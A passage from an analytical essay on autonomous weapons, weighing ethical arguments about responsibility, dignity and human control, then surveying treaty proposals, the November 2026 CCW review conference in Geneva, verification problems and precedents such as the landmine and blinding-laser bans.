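Within those conditions, Wood is right that a lack of live supervision does not by itself remove responsibility. But the kind of control Wood defends requires little. By this account, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is simply using it criminally. A weapon can therefore be under control in Wood's sense and still be a terrible thing to launch. The assumption of good faith also overlooks the many officers who are neither criminals nor especially careful, and who work in a hurry. Wood's argument makes it more pressing to decide what such officers must know and be able to do before launching a weapon.

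The missile gun passes Sparrow's test easily. If it shot down an airliner, investigators would ask who had switched it to automatic and what that person knew about the air traffic nearby. Someone is also responsible for launching the city drone, but that person may be hard to hold to account in practice. If the drone had done well in tests, a prosecutor might be unable to show that the officer was reckless, and the engineers and generals could each blame someone else. As Heyns puts it, "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is." That is a good reason to keep the drone grounded until someone has accepted responsibility for what it does.

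### Dignity, and the comparison with artillery

The dignity argument applies even when nothing goes wrong and the weapon kills a lawful target. In Heyns's version, it goes roughly like this:

1. Even in war, it is acceptable to kill people only if a human being has deliberated about using force against them and taken on the moral burden of doing so.
2. An autonomous weapon kills people about whom no human being has deliberated.
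3. So it wrongs those people, including enemy fighters whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

Heyns told the Human Rights Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter," according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against these weapons, argues that machines cannot understand or respect the value of a human life because they are not alive.

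The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a legal version of the argument, which Heyns adopts. Human rights law forbids "arbitrary" killing. Asaro argues that the law of armed conflict implicitly requires a human to decide whether to use lethal force, and that nobody may delegate this decision to an automatic process. On this view, every killing without human judgement is arbitrary and therefore unlawful, however accurate the weapon is.

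Heyns supports the idea with comparisons from the courts. Hardly anyone would let a computer sentence a defendant to death, even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a judge's. Many lawyers also object to mandatory death sentences, because the legislature sets the punishment before anyone hears the case. These examples show that people care who decides as well as whether the decision is correct. They are weaker guides to war, as Heyns partly concedes, because a battle is an emergency. A judge hears the defendant and can take weeks to decide, whereas an enemy soldier gets no hearing from anyone.

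The obvious objection is that death by artillery is no more dignified. A shell doesn't understand the value of life either, and the gunners may be many kilometres away and never learn whom they killed. Sparrow faced this problem when he centred his case on respect in a later article, *Robots and Respect*, arguing that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or even convey disrespect. A 2016 reply with the same main title calls that distinction illusory. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, also find that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

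Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the human decision is different in the two cases. Before a barrage, someone normally judges that the enemy is in a particular place and is worth attacking now. The officer who launches the city drone judges only that people of a certain description will probably turn up. This difference is real, but it is a matter of degree, and it does not separate autonomous weapons from ordinary ones. Gunners who shell a road at random intervals to keep traffic off it know as little about their victims as that officer does. Heyns also asks only for deliberation somewhere in the process, not before every shot. Sending an autonomous weapon against a trench that scouts have just watched might well meet that requirement.

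So the argument is best read as an objection to anonymous killing, whatever the weapon. Heyns says similar reasoning helped bring about the ban on landmines, and Sparrow makes a related complaint about anti-personnel mines. Read this way, the argument is consistent, and the comparison with artillery does not defeat it, provided its supporters accept that it also condemns some artillery fire.

Heyns also suggests that people could perhaps claim the right to take life in war only while they risk their own. This argument is too broad, because it would rule out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which most supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons do not propose to give up.

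The dignity argument doesn't apply to the missile gun, because Heyns confines it to force used against people. It is strongest against the city drone, because nobody has thought about the particular people who will die. Suppose instead that the officer gives the drone a photograph of one enemy commander and tells it to find that face. Heyns says a person has then chosen the target, so the drone may not be fully autonomous if the attack follows soon enough. Under the American definition, it would be semi-autonomous. Many people would find it just as frightening, especially in the hands of a government that hunts its opponents. Anyone who wants to forbid that drone needs a different argument, about assassination or repression.

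### Killing for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser thought the existing objections were too weak to explain why so many people are repelled by these weapons. They offered two objections of their own in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015).

One objection is that a machine that follows rules will make moral mistakes, because no list of rules can capture morality and people need sensitivity and imagination to see how a rule applies to a new case. This objection was stronger when programmers wrote the rules by hand. Many current systems learn from examples, so they might imitate good judgement without anybody writing it down. Whether they do so reliably has to be tested, which makes the objection part of the question of what machines can do.

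Their other objection grants that the machine might behave perfectly:

1. To kill rightly in war, one must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it has no attitudes and nothing strikes it as a reason.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if it chooses exactly as a good soldier would.

To make this persuasive, Purves and colleagues describe two soldiers who never break a rule. One is a sociopath, unmoved by moral considerations, and the other is a racist who wants to kill members of a group he hates but shoots only lawful targets. Most people would not want either of them in the army. Armies cannot screen out every sociopath, but recruiting them as a matter of policy is very different. Purves and colleagues think that fielding autonomous weapons widely would amount to such a policy.

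I think these examples persuade partly for the wrong reason. People worry that the racist will murder someone as soon as nobody is watching, and it is hard to set that worry aside even when a philosopher stipulates that he won't. A machine could be dangerous too, but not because it hates anyone. And if the racist shoots an enemy who is about to kill his comrade, it is natural to say that he did the right thing but is a bad man. Purves and colleagues disagree. They hold that intentions affect whether the act itself was right, and point out that we judge police officers partly by their motives, even when they are doing their jobs.

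The word "choose" is also a problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, contends that both this argument and Sparrow's rest on an incoherent assumption. This is plausible, since it is odd to insist that a machine really chooses whom to kill but has no reasons. If it does not really choose, the choice belongs to the people who built and launched it, and they may have had good reasons. The philosopher James Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also concludes that the argument is unsound.

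Purves and colleagues could reply that the officer had reasons to launch the drone, but no reason to kill this person in particular. That is a fair point, although it brings their argument close to Heyns's. It also means, strangely, that their objection would apply to a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the first selects its victim. They accept this, but add that the first mine might still be the better weapon overall because it would spare civilians.

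This argument again does not apply to the missile gun. Purves and colleagues mention the Phalanx, a gun of this type, and say it is not yet the sort of weapon they mean. Their argument clearly covers the city drone. If the argument works, there is something wrong with every killing the drone carries out, including those a conscientious soldier would have approved.

### Could machines behave better than soldiers?

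Human soldiers often behave badly. They get frightened, exhausted and angry, and some take revenge. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine without these emotions could obey the law of armed conflict more consistently, and that it would be worth using if it did better than the average soldier, even if it were imperfect.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which is sympathetic to Arkin, says he relies mainly on a study of American troops in Iraq that the US Army's Office of the Surgeon General published in 2006. Soldiers admitted to war crimes, described others they had seen but not reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. Heyns, though an opponent, agrees that human compliance with the law is "appallingly low" and that any improvement would be a significant gain.

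Arkin's argument depends on two factual claims, that soldiers often break the law and that machines in the same situations would do less harm. The Iraq study supports the first claim, at least for one army in one war, but provides no evidence about machines. Fear and anger cause some wrongful killings, but others happen because someone mistakes a civilian for a fighter, and a machine that feels neither can make the same mistake. Heyns gives the example of a weapon that must distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes.

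This is much harder in a city than at sea because the drone has to pick out a few fighters among many civilians, whereas the missile gun faces no such crowd. Suppose the drone passes over 10,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, and its software recognises 95% of the fighters but wrongly classifies 1% of the civilians as fighters. It will pick out about 48 fighters and about 100 civilians, so two-thirds of its targets will be civilians. To get down to one civilian for every 100 fighters, the ratio in Simpson and Müller's example, it would have to misclassify no more than about one civilian in 21,000.

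A soldier in that city would also make mistakes, and nobody has shown whether the soldier or the machine would make more. Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question, and cite Arkin on one side and the roboticist Noel Sharkey on the other. The hit rates from Ukraine do not settle it, because they are weak evidence of whether a machine could tell whom to aim at. Heyns proposes a useful test, in which experts try to work out from the results of attacks whether people or machines chose the targets. A fair comparison would give soldiers and machines the same scenes, including people who are surrendering, wounded or in disguise.

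Heyns also thinks that the average soldier is too low a standard. We expect more of airlines than of ordinary drivers. Soldiers are usually judged by other soldiers, who tend to sympathise, and there is no good reason to extend that leniency to a product. The average also leaves out the best behaviour. Soldiers sometimes show mercy when the law would let them shoot, and an army of machines built to meet the legal minimum would not. It would also have no soldiers to refuse criminal orders. A machine that obeys the law under a decent government could act very differently if its owners changed its settings.

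### The duty to spare one's own troops

Strawser, who co-wrote the argument about right reasons, is also known for an argument that can be used to support autonomous weapons. In 2010 he proposed a principle of unnecessary risk, which holds that someone who orders another person to achieve a good aim should not expose that person to lethal danger unless the danger helps to achieve the aim in a way that safer means cannot. He used it to argue that states have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. Purves and colleagues say that there is clearly an analogous argument for autonomous weapons, and that they find it compelling.

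*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must avoid exposing their troops to unnecessary lethal, psychological and moral risk, and that no other feasible technology reduces these risks as much. It concludes that states have an obligation to deploy autonomous weapons if the weapons are "technologically sophisticated", meaning that they comply with the laws of war as well as the average system with a human in the loop.

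The argument depends almost entirely on that condition, which is the same unproven claim that Arkin relies on. The additional benefit to soldiers may also be modest where they already work by remote control. Autonomy might spare these distant operators some of the psychological harm of killing, but that is also an empirical question, and they might feel just as guilty about a weapon they could not call back.

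A state can also make its soldiers safer by moving the danger onto foreign civilians. Strawser's principle forbids means that are unjust or make the world worse, but it provides no way to identify them. Simpson and Müller use a numerical example to develop a test. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1-in-500,000 risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 40. The government could cut the risk for 19 million of them to 1 in 19 million, while raising it for the other million to 1 in 100,000. Expected deaths would fall to 11, but the million people whose risk rose fivefold would have a legitimate complaint. Now suppose the government could instead remove the risk entirely for half the population and halve it for everyone else. Expected deaths would fall to 10, and although some people would gain more than others, nobody would be worse off.

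Simpson and Müller argue that sending machines in place of soldiers is fair only if it resembles that last policy. The soldiers may gain the most, but enemy civilians must also be safer than they would be with an all-human force, and their risk must be as low as the technology allows. The total risk matters, not just the risk per attack. A drone that killed half as many civilians per attack, but led its owners to attack three times as often, would increase civilian deaths by 50%.

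The missile gun easily meets this test. It may save an entire crew while adding very little danger for anyone else, so a navy that refused to use it would arguably be failing its sailors. The city drone would protect the soldiers who would otherwise have to search the streets, but Strawser's principle gives no reason to launch it until someone shows that it would not endanger more civilians.

### If the machines became reliable

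Suppose good tests one day show that the city drone kills half as many civilians as soldiers doing the same job, and that its owners do not use it more often. Arkin's and Strawser's arguments would then favour using it, because the condition both depend on would be met.

Sparrow meant his argument to rule out a whole class of weapons, however accurate. If his critics are right that the people who deploy a weapon can answer for it, his argument supports only a demand for accountability, which governments could meet with clear rules, records and investigations. The argument from right reasons would still count against the drone, but Purves and colleagues do not argue for an absolute prohibition. They say other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if machines made significantly fewer moral or practical mistakes than soldiers.

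Heyns calls the question of principle overriding, because if it is wrong for machines to determine who dies, no amount of technical skill can make it right. Of the arguments here, only the dignity argument would still support a permanent ban on a reliable drone. That ban would cover only killing people without human deliberation, so it would not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles.

Under such a ban, some civilians would die whom the machine would have spared. Heyns acknowledges this and expects the question to keep troubling the debate. Accepting those deaths is not absurd, since many people reject torture even when they believe it would save lives. But torture clearly wrongs its victim, and it is much less clear that a fighter is wronged further when the missile that kills him comes from a machine rather than a distant gunner. No experiment could refute the dignity argument, but I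 find it too uncertain to justify letting more civilians die.

For now the disagreement matters less, because people who care only about results and people who object on principle can both support the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Nobody has shown that a machine can reliably pick out fighters in a crowded city, so those who care only about results also have reason to oppose the city drone. Unlike Heyns, they would want to reconsider the prohibition if the evidence changed.

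## What would a prohibition forbid, and why have states not agreed on one?

Most supporters of a treaty would ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and would limit how armed forces use the rest. Governments have not agreed on this partly because the United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, and partly because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons lets any one of its 128 parties block a decision. In November 2026 those parties gave their experts two years to draft an "instrument", but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

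### What the proposals would ban and allow

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the best-known version of the two-tier approach. Besides a ban on unpredictable weapons and those that target people, its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls for limits on the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, and on the area, duration, situations and scale of their use. The ICRC's 2021 position suggests attacking only objects that are military by nature, using the weapons only where there are no civilians, and keeping a person able to supervise them and switch them off.

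The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants nearly the same thing, despite its name. Its published policy would ban weapons that use sensors to target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, and would require users to keep control of the rest.

The CCW's own draft comes from its Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all the convention's members. Diplomats call it the "rolling text" because the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising it between sessions. In *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks closely, reports technical debates about how to define the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means.

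The 2025 drafts would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict, and required "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over all others. They had no separate ban on targeting people. The prohibition would change little by itself, because using such weapons is already illegal. The requirement for control could change more, depending on how strictly governments interpret "context-appropriate".

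Even this text grew weaker. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants in an online consultation in January 2026 complained that it lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. On September 4 the group adopted its final report by consensus. Turkey's delegate had told the session that the elements were "a significant achievement" and a solid basis for future work, according to an automatic UN transcript. Others thought governments had agreed on words rather than substance, and a legal analysis of the report, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

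China has proposed a much narrower ban. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. They carry enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

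In 2022 China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and said other autonomous weapons were acceptable if they stayed under human control. An army would have little use for a weapon with all five features, since it could not choose what the weapon attacked or call it off. China can therefore support a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

The United States and Britain have also proposed prohibitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles that they submitted with Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others "on the basis of international humanitarian law". These would mostly apply existing rules to autonomous weapons, for example by prohibiting any designed to attack civilians. Nearly every government can therefore say it supports prohibiting some autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about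 whether a prohibition should go further than current law.

### How the proposals would treat three systems

| Proposal | Missile-defence gun | Harpy, which hunts radars | Software that lists suspected fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Allowed, with duties to keep control | Allowed only if its users can meaningfully control it | Not covered |
| Red Cross | Allowed, with limits | Allowed only under tight limits, and perhaps only after a redesign | Not covered |
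| Expert group's 2025 drafts | Allowed | Allowed with "context-appropriate" judgement and control | Not covered |
| China | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

No proposal would ban a warship's missile-defence gun, because the gun attacks objects rather than people and a sailor can switch it off. The objection governments sometimes raise, that a treaty would leave their crews defenceless, applies only to a total ban.

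The Harpy is harder to judge. It attacks radars, which are military objects, so a ban on targeting people would not cover it, even though the explosion may kill the radar's crew. But it searches a large area and needs no link to an operator. If the Red Cross's 2021 suggestions became law, an army could probably use it only over a small area with no civilians, and its maker might have to add a way to cancel an attack. Under China's definition, the Harpy is acceptable because it attacks only one kind of target and does not learn.

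None of the four proposals covers the software, because it does not attack anything. This seriously limits what a treaty could achieve, since an army could obey the strictest of these proposals and still bomb hundreds of people from a list that nobody had checked properly. Lavender, which has probably caused more public alarm than any autonomous weapon, would remain subject only to existing law.

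The ban on targeting people also draws an awkward line between soldiers in a vehicle and soldiers outside it. Suppose a drone searches for military trucks and destroys one with two soldiers inside. It has attacked an object, so the Red Cross's proposal would limit such drones without banning them. If the soldiers got out and the drone attacked them, it would break the ban. The main ethical ground for the ban, that no person deliberated about killing them, applies equally in both cases. There is a good practical reason for the distinction, because software can recognise a truck more reliably than it can tell a fighter from a civilian, but this reason would weaken if the software improved.

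The four proposals differ most over a weapon like the drone that searches a city for enemy fighters. The Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots would ban it outright. The expert group's drafts would ban it only if nobody could use it lawfully, and its maker would argue that somebody could. China's definition would not cover it if it had an off switch.

### Where governments stand

On October 29, 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for it and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

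The resolution went further than the previous year's, which 156 states supported. The 2025 text, as Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes it, asked governments to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". But neither resolution could oblige the CCW to act, and an "instrument" need not be a treaty, so a vote for the 2025 resolution was not necessarily a vote for binding rules. A better measure of support for binding rules is Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count from the middle of the November conference. According to the legal news service Jurist, though, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

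Opinion polls also suggest broad support. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. But "control" is easy to agree with, and the result doesn't show which weapons people would give up.

**The United States** prefers voluntary guidelines. It argues that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons, and that a treaty could forbid technology that might make attacks more accurate. It voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, but its opposition has hardened since then. The accuracy argument is reasonable against a total ban, but less persuasive against a two-tier treaty, which would leave most weapons legal and could make exceptions or allow later revision.

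**Russia** also says that existing law is enough. At the conference it cited a working paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia is fielding weapons that a treaty might restrict, such as the AI-guided Molniya, but that does not prove its legal argument is insincere.

Israel has long argued that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. It also makes the Harpy and exports similar weapons, so binding limits could reduce its sales and restrict its military options.

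**India** voted against the 2023 resolution. It considered a binding treaty premature and wanted the subject to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. It also worries that rules could stigmatise useful technology or widen the gap between countries that have it and those that do not. India was not among the five states that voted against the 2026 resolution.

China said in 2018 that it wanted a treaty against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not against developing them. This position, combined with how China defines such weapons, lets it keep building autonomous weapons while appearing more willing than the United States to make rules.

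**Britain** agrees with the United States that the law has no gap, but it emphasises human involvement more. **France and Germany** want the CCW to adopt the two-tier approach. They would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the others. Most of the effect would come from the regulations, because few armed forces would admit to owning a weapon that the ban covers.

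Ukraine has endorsed the voluntary, American-led political declaration on military AI. It has good reason to be wary of binding limits, because it depends on automated drones to resist a larger invader that might not join a treaty or obey one. However, weapons of this kind also threaten Ukraine's own people.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They and many African, Latin American and Caribbean governments argue that the existing rules were written for human decision-makers, and that binding limits will be much harder to agree once the weapons are common. Many of these states do not make such weapons, so they would give up little under a ban. But the weapons might be used against them, and they have as much interest in the rules as the countries that make them.

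### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW works by adding protocols, each covering one type of weapon or problem. Its members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh took place in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Governments had to decide what the expert group should do next, because its mandate was ending.

The CCW's members decide by consensus and do not vote when talks stall, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus has shifted from an aspiration to "a requirement without which action is impossible". The convention's last protocol, on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, dates from 2003.

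Each state decides for itself whether to join a new protocol, but adopting one requires consensus, so Russia and the United States can block rules that they would never have had to accept. They have a reason to object even to a protocol they don't join, since it could influence their allies and customers and make their own weapons look illegitimate. The best argument for consensus is that a weapons treaty achieves little without the countries that have the weapons, but this is less convincing because those countries could still decline to join a protocol adopted by consensus.

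The conference had two proposed timetables to consider. The seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia wanted neither timetable and preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

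Russia first objected to procedure. On November 12 and 13 it had held up two smaller CCW meetings by demanding limits on observers, chiefly the European Union, which often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and any member to be able to end the whole session by alleging a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions.

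The review conference opened on November 16 with the same dispute. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda. The conference had to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining was done in private.

The most detailed account of that bargaining is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and the report relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the changes to the text show what each side gave up:

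| Text | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Mandate for 2024–2026 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| Peru's proposal, October 23 | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, November 20 | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Later that night | Produce "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
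| Final version | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported Peru's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. Delegates also struggled to understand what a "framework protocol" would be, because the CCW is already a framework for protocols.

On the last night, Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. Delegates said privately that the head of the Russian delegation had insisted there were no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Russia therefore took much of the blame. But the United States also opposed a treaty mandate, and did not need to block one because Russia was already doing so.

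The final mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. It leaves open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and Jurist reports that the group will recommend one of the two after drafting. The mandate also does not require the text to prohibit or restrict anything. For a binding protocol, the experts would have to agree on a text by consensus and the CCW's members would have to adopt it by consensus. Each government would then decide whether to join.

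### Progress or collapse?

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result "a significant step forward". The ministry described a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

The change in wording gives some support to this view. Under the old mandate, the experts were asked to produce only "a set of elements", according to a UN (2025) document, but they are now asked to produce the instrument itself. Russia and the United States both accepted that change, although they had wanted open-ended discussions. The experts are also supposed to finish within two years. According to *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, Thöni said the coming work would clarify which weapons should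 be prohibited and which could be regulated. If so, the talks will still cover prohibitions, even though the word is no longer in the mandate.

Other reports described a failure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as saying that the talks had collapsed because the conference had met to approve negotiations on a binding treaty and did not do so. The Associated Press wrote in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that efforts to set rules had "run aground". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged governments to reject any mandate that did not specify what the talks should produce, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

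*'Killer robots'* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that favours new laws, who fairly called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". "Collapse" is too strong, because the talks produced a decision and will continue. The Swiss description is too generous, because a government that wants to delay can agree to "elaborate" a text for two years, remove anything demanding from it, and then refuse to make it binding. The expert group's September report shows how this could happen, if Løvold is right that the United States and Russia had "heavily watered down" that text too.

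### Could anyone check that states obeyed a ban?

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve every attack on a vehicle. A drone could show the operator a picture and wait for approval, or run slightly different software and attack without approval. Its camera, computer and warhead would be the same in both cases. An inspector could find the approved software on every drone at the factory and still not know what software the army would load a week later.

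Arms inspectors have usually counted things they could see, such as missile silos, bombers and stocks of chemicals. They cannot check software this way, because an engineer can replace the code in minutes. Governments would also refuse to show rivals their targeting software, because an enemy who understood it could learn to fool it.

Some violations would leave physical evidence. Investigators who examined wreckage from the new Molniya drone found that it had no radio link, so nobody could have supervised it in flight. This did not prove that the drone had chosen its own target, because an operator might have locked it onto one before launch. Finding a radio link would not prove human control either, because the operator may never have used it.

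A drone could carry software that recognises people without breaking a ban on targeting them. Many freely available vision programs recognise both people and trucks, and a drone may need to recognise people in order to avoid them. To check compliance, investigators would have to find out what the software did after recognising someone. They might manage this with a captured drone if its memory survived and they could get past any encryption.

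In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed another approach, in which armed forces would keep a record of each attack, including the human decision to carry it out. At the time, the force would also compute a short digital fingerprint of the record and lodge it with an international body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the attack, but it would change if anyone altered the record. If investigators later questioned a strike, the force would have to produce a record that matched the fingerprint.

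Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of every file. For example, if an army carried out 1,000 attacks and had no proper approval for 20 of them, a random sample of 100 records would include at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time. The army could still cheat by leaving attacks out, so inspectors would have to compare the records with strikes they knew about from other evidence. The army could also order someone to press "approve" without looking, and the record would appear valid. Inspectors could therefore check whether someone approved an attack much more reliably than whether that person thought about it.

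An unverifiable treaty can still do some good. Many officers obey the law without expecting an inspection, and a ban gives engineers and officials a reason to refuse unlawful orders. But countries sometimes cheat when inspections are weak and the weapon seems valuable. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme to develop biological weapons after joining the 1972 treaty that banned them. With autonomous weapons, a government could also obey the treaty sincerely in peacetime and then change the software on the first day of a war.

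Verification is therefore a serious problem for any rule about human supervision. The problem is smaller for a ban on testing or selling weapons designed to hunt people, because sales leave evidence such as contracts, brochures and customers. A treaty that banned these activities and required states to keep records would expose some violations, especially large or repeated ones, but states still could not be sure that a rival had not secretly prepared to switch off human approval.

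### Blinding lasers

The International Committee of the Red Cross's preferred precedent is the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. It points out that states agreed to the ban before the weapons were in widespread use. The ban has lasted, and no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding lasers is quite narrow and has no inspections. It prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or disable sensors. It does not outlaw these lasers if they blind someone by accident. The two-tier approach is similar because it also prohibits a particular use of a technology rather than the technology itself.

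However, blinding lasers were easier to give up. Armies had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and the thought of thousands of blinded veterans horrified the public. The United States had already turned against the weapons by the time it agreed to the ban. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, solve the serious military problem of radio jamming, and several countries already use or sell them. A laser designed to blind is also easier to recognise than a drone whose software has changed. The 1995 ban shows that the CCW can prohibit a weapon early, but its members had much less to lose then.

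### Anti-personnel mines and treaties outside the CCW

States in the CCW could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. In 1996 they adopted tighter restrictions, which many governments thought were too weak. Canada then invited willing countries to write a ban of their own. They negotiated under rules that allowed a vote and finished the text in September 1997. 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December, and membership eventually passed 160. A similar group produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008.

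A weapons treaty can change behaviour even when major powers stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in the weapon almost disappeared. Even the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for many years.

The treaty has held up less well among countries that fear invasion. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, and their withdrawals have since taken effect. Ukraine, which the United States had agreed in 2024 to supply with anti-personnel mines, also said it was suspending its obligations. These governments wanted back a weapon they had given up in safer times. Autonomous drones appeal to the same countries because they fear invasion.

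Supporters of a treaty are already considering a similar route. Before the November conference ended, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the ones that banned mines and cluster munitions. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW.

States that want a treaty could also use the General Assembly. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. A majority could adopt an autonomous weapons treaty the same way if the CCW fails in 2028, or even sooner. But the 163 governments that voted in favour in October might not all support this, because many of them may have wanted to keep the talks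 in the CCW.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a less encouraging example. It also came from the General Assembly, and 122 states voted to adopt it, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it or disarmed because of it. Supporters say it strengthens the stigma against the weapons, an effect that is hard to measure.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have an effect between those of the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons. Like landmines, autonomous drones are cheap enough for many smaller countries to buy, so a treaty could slow their spread by limiting sales. If large European states joined, their arms companies would have to design weapons that complied, and foreign companies that wanted to sell to those states might have to do the same. But the countries using these weapons most heavily are at war or preparing for it, and Russia and the United States would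 almost certainly stay out.

Waiting until 2028 would give the CCW a last chance to produce rules that both might accept, but it would also give armed forces two more years to buy weapons that they would then be reluctant to give up. Governments that want a treaty can reduce that risk by drafting their own text now while still taking part in the Geneva talks. The hardest test for such a treaty would be whether countries on Russia's border would join, and whether they would stay if they came to believe that they needed the banned weapons to defend themselves.

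## How could modernisation and strong human oversight support each other?

Some people take a position between banning autonomous weapons and leaving them to existing law. They hold that a state can modernise its weapons and keep strong human oversight, and that each makes the other easier. Their case is good for weapons that operate briefly in empty places. It is weaker for weapons used in cities, and it depends on governments keeping safeguards that protect foreign civilians but do not help win battles. The position also allows outright bans, such as the rule that no machine may decide to use nuclear weapons.

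### The argument

Supporters rarely spell out every step, but their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Commanders need weapons that do what they intend.
2. Testing, limits on use and records of past attacks make weapons more predictable.
3. Armed forces trust predictable weapons, and so adopt them sooner.
4. People can exercise judgement before an attack, so oversight need not slow the attack itself.
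5. Governments will keep the safeguards when they become inconvenient.
6. So a state can modernise and keep strong human oversight, and the oversight will help it to modernise.

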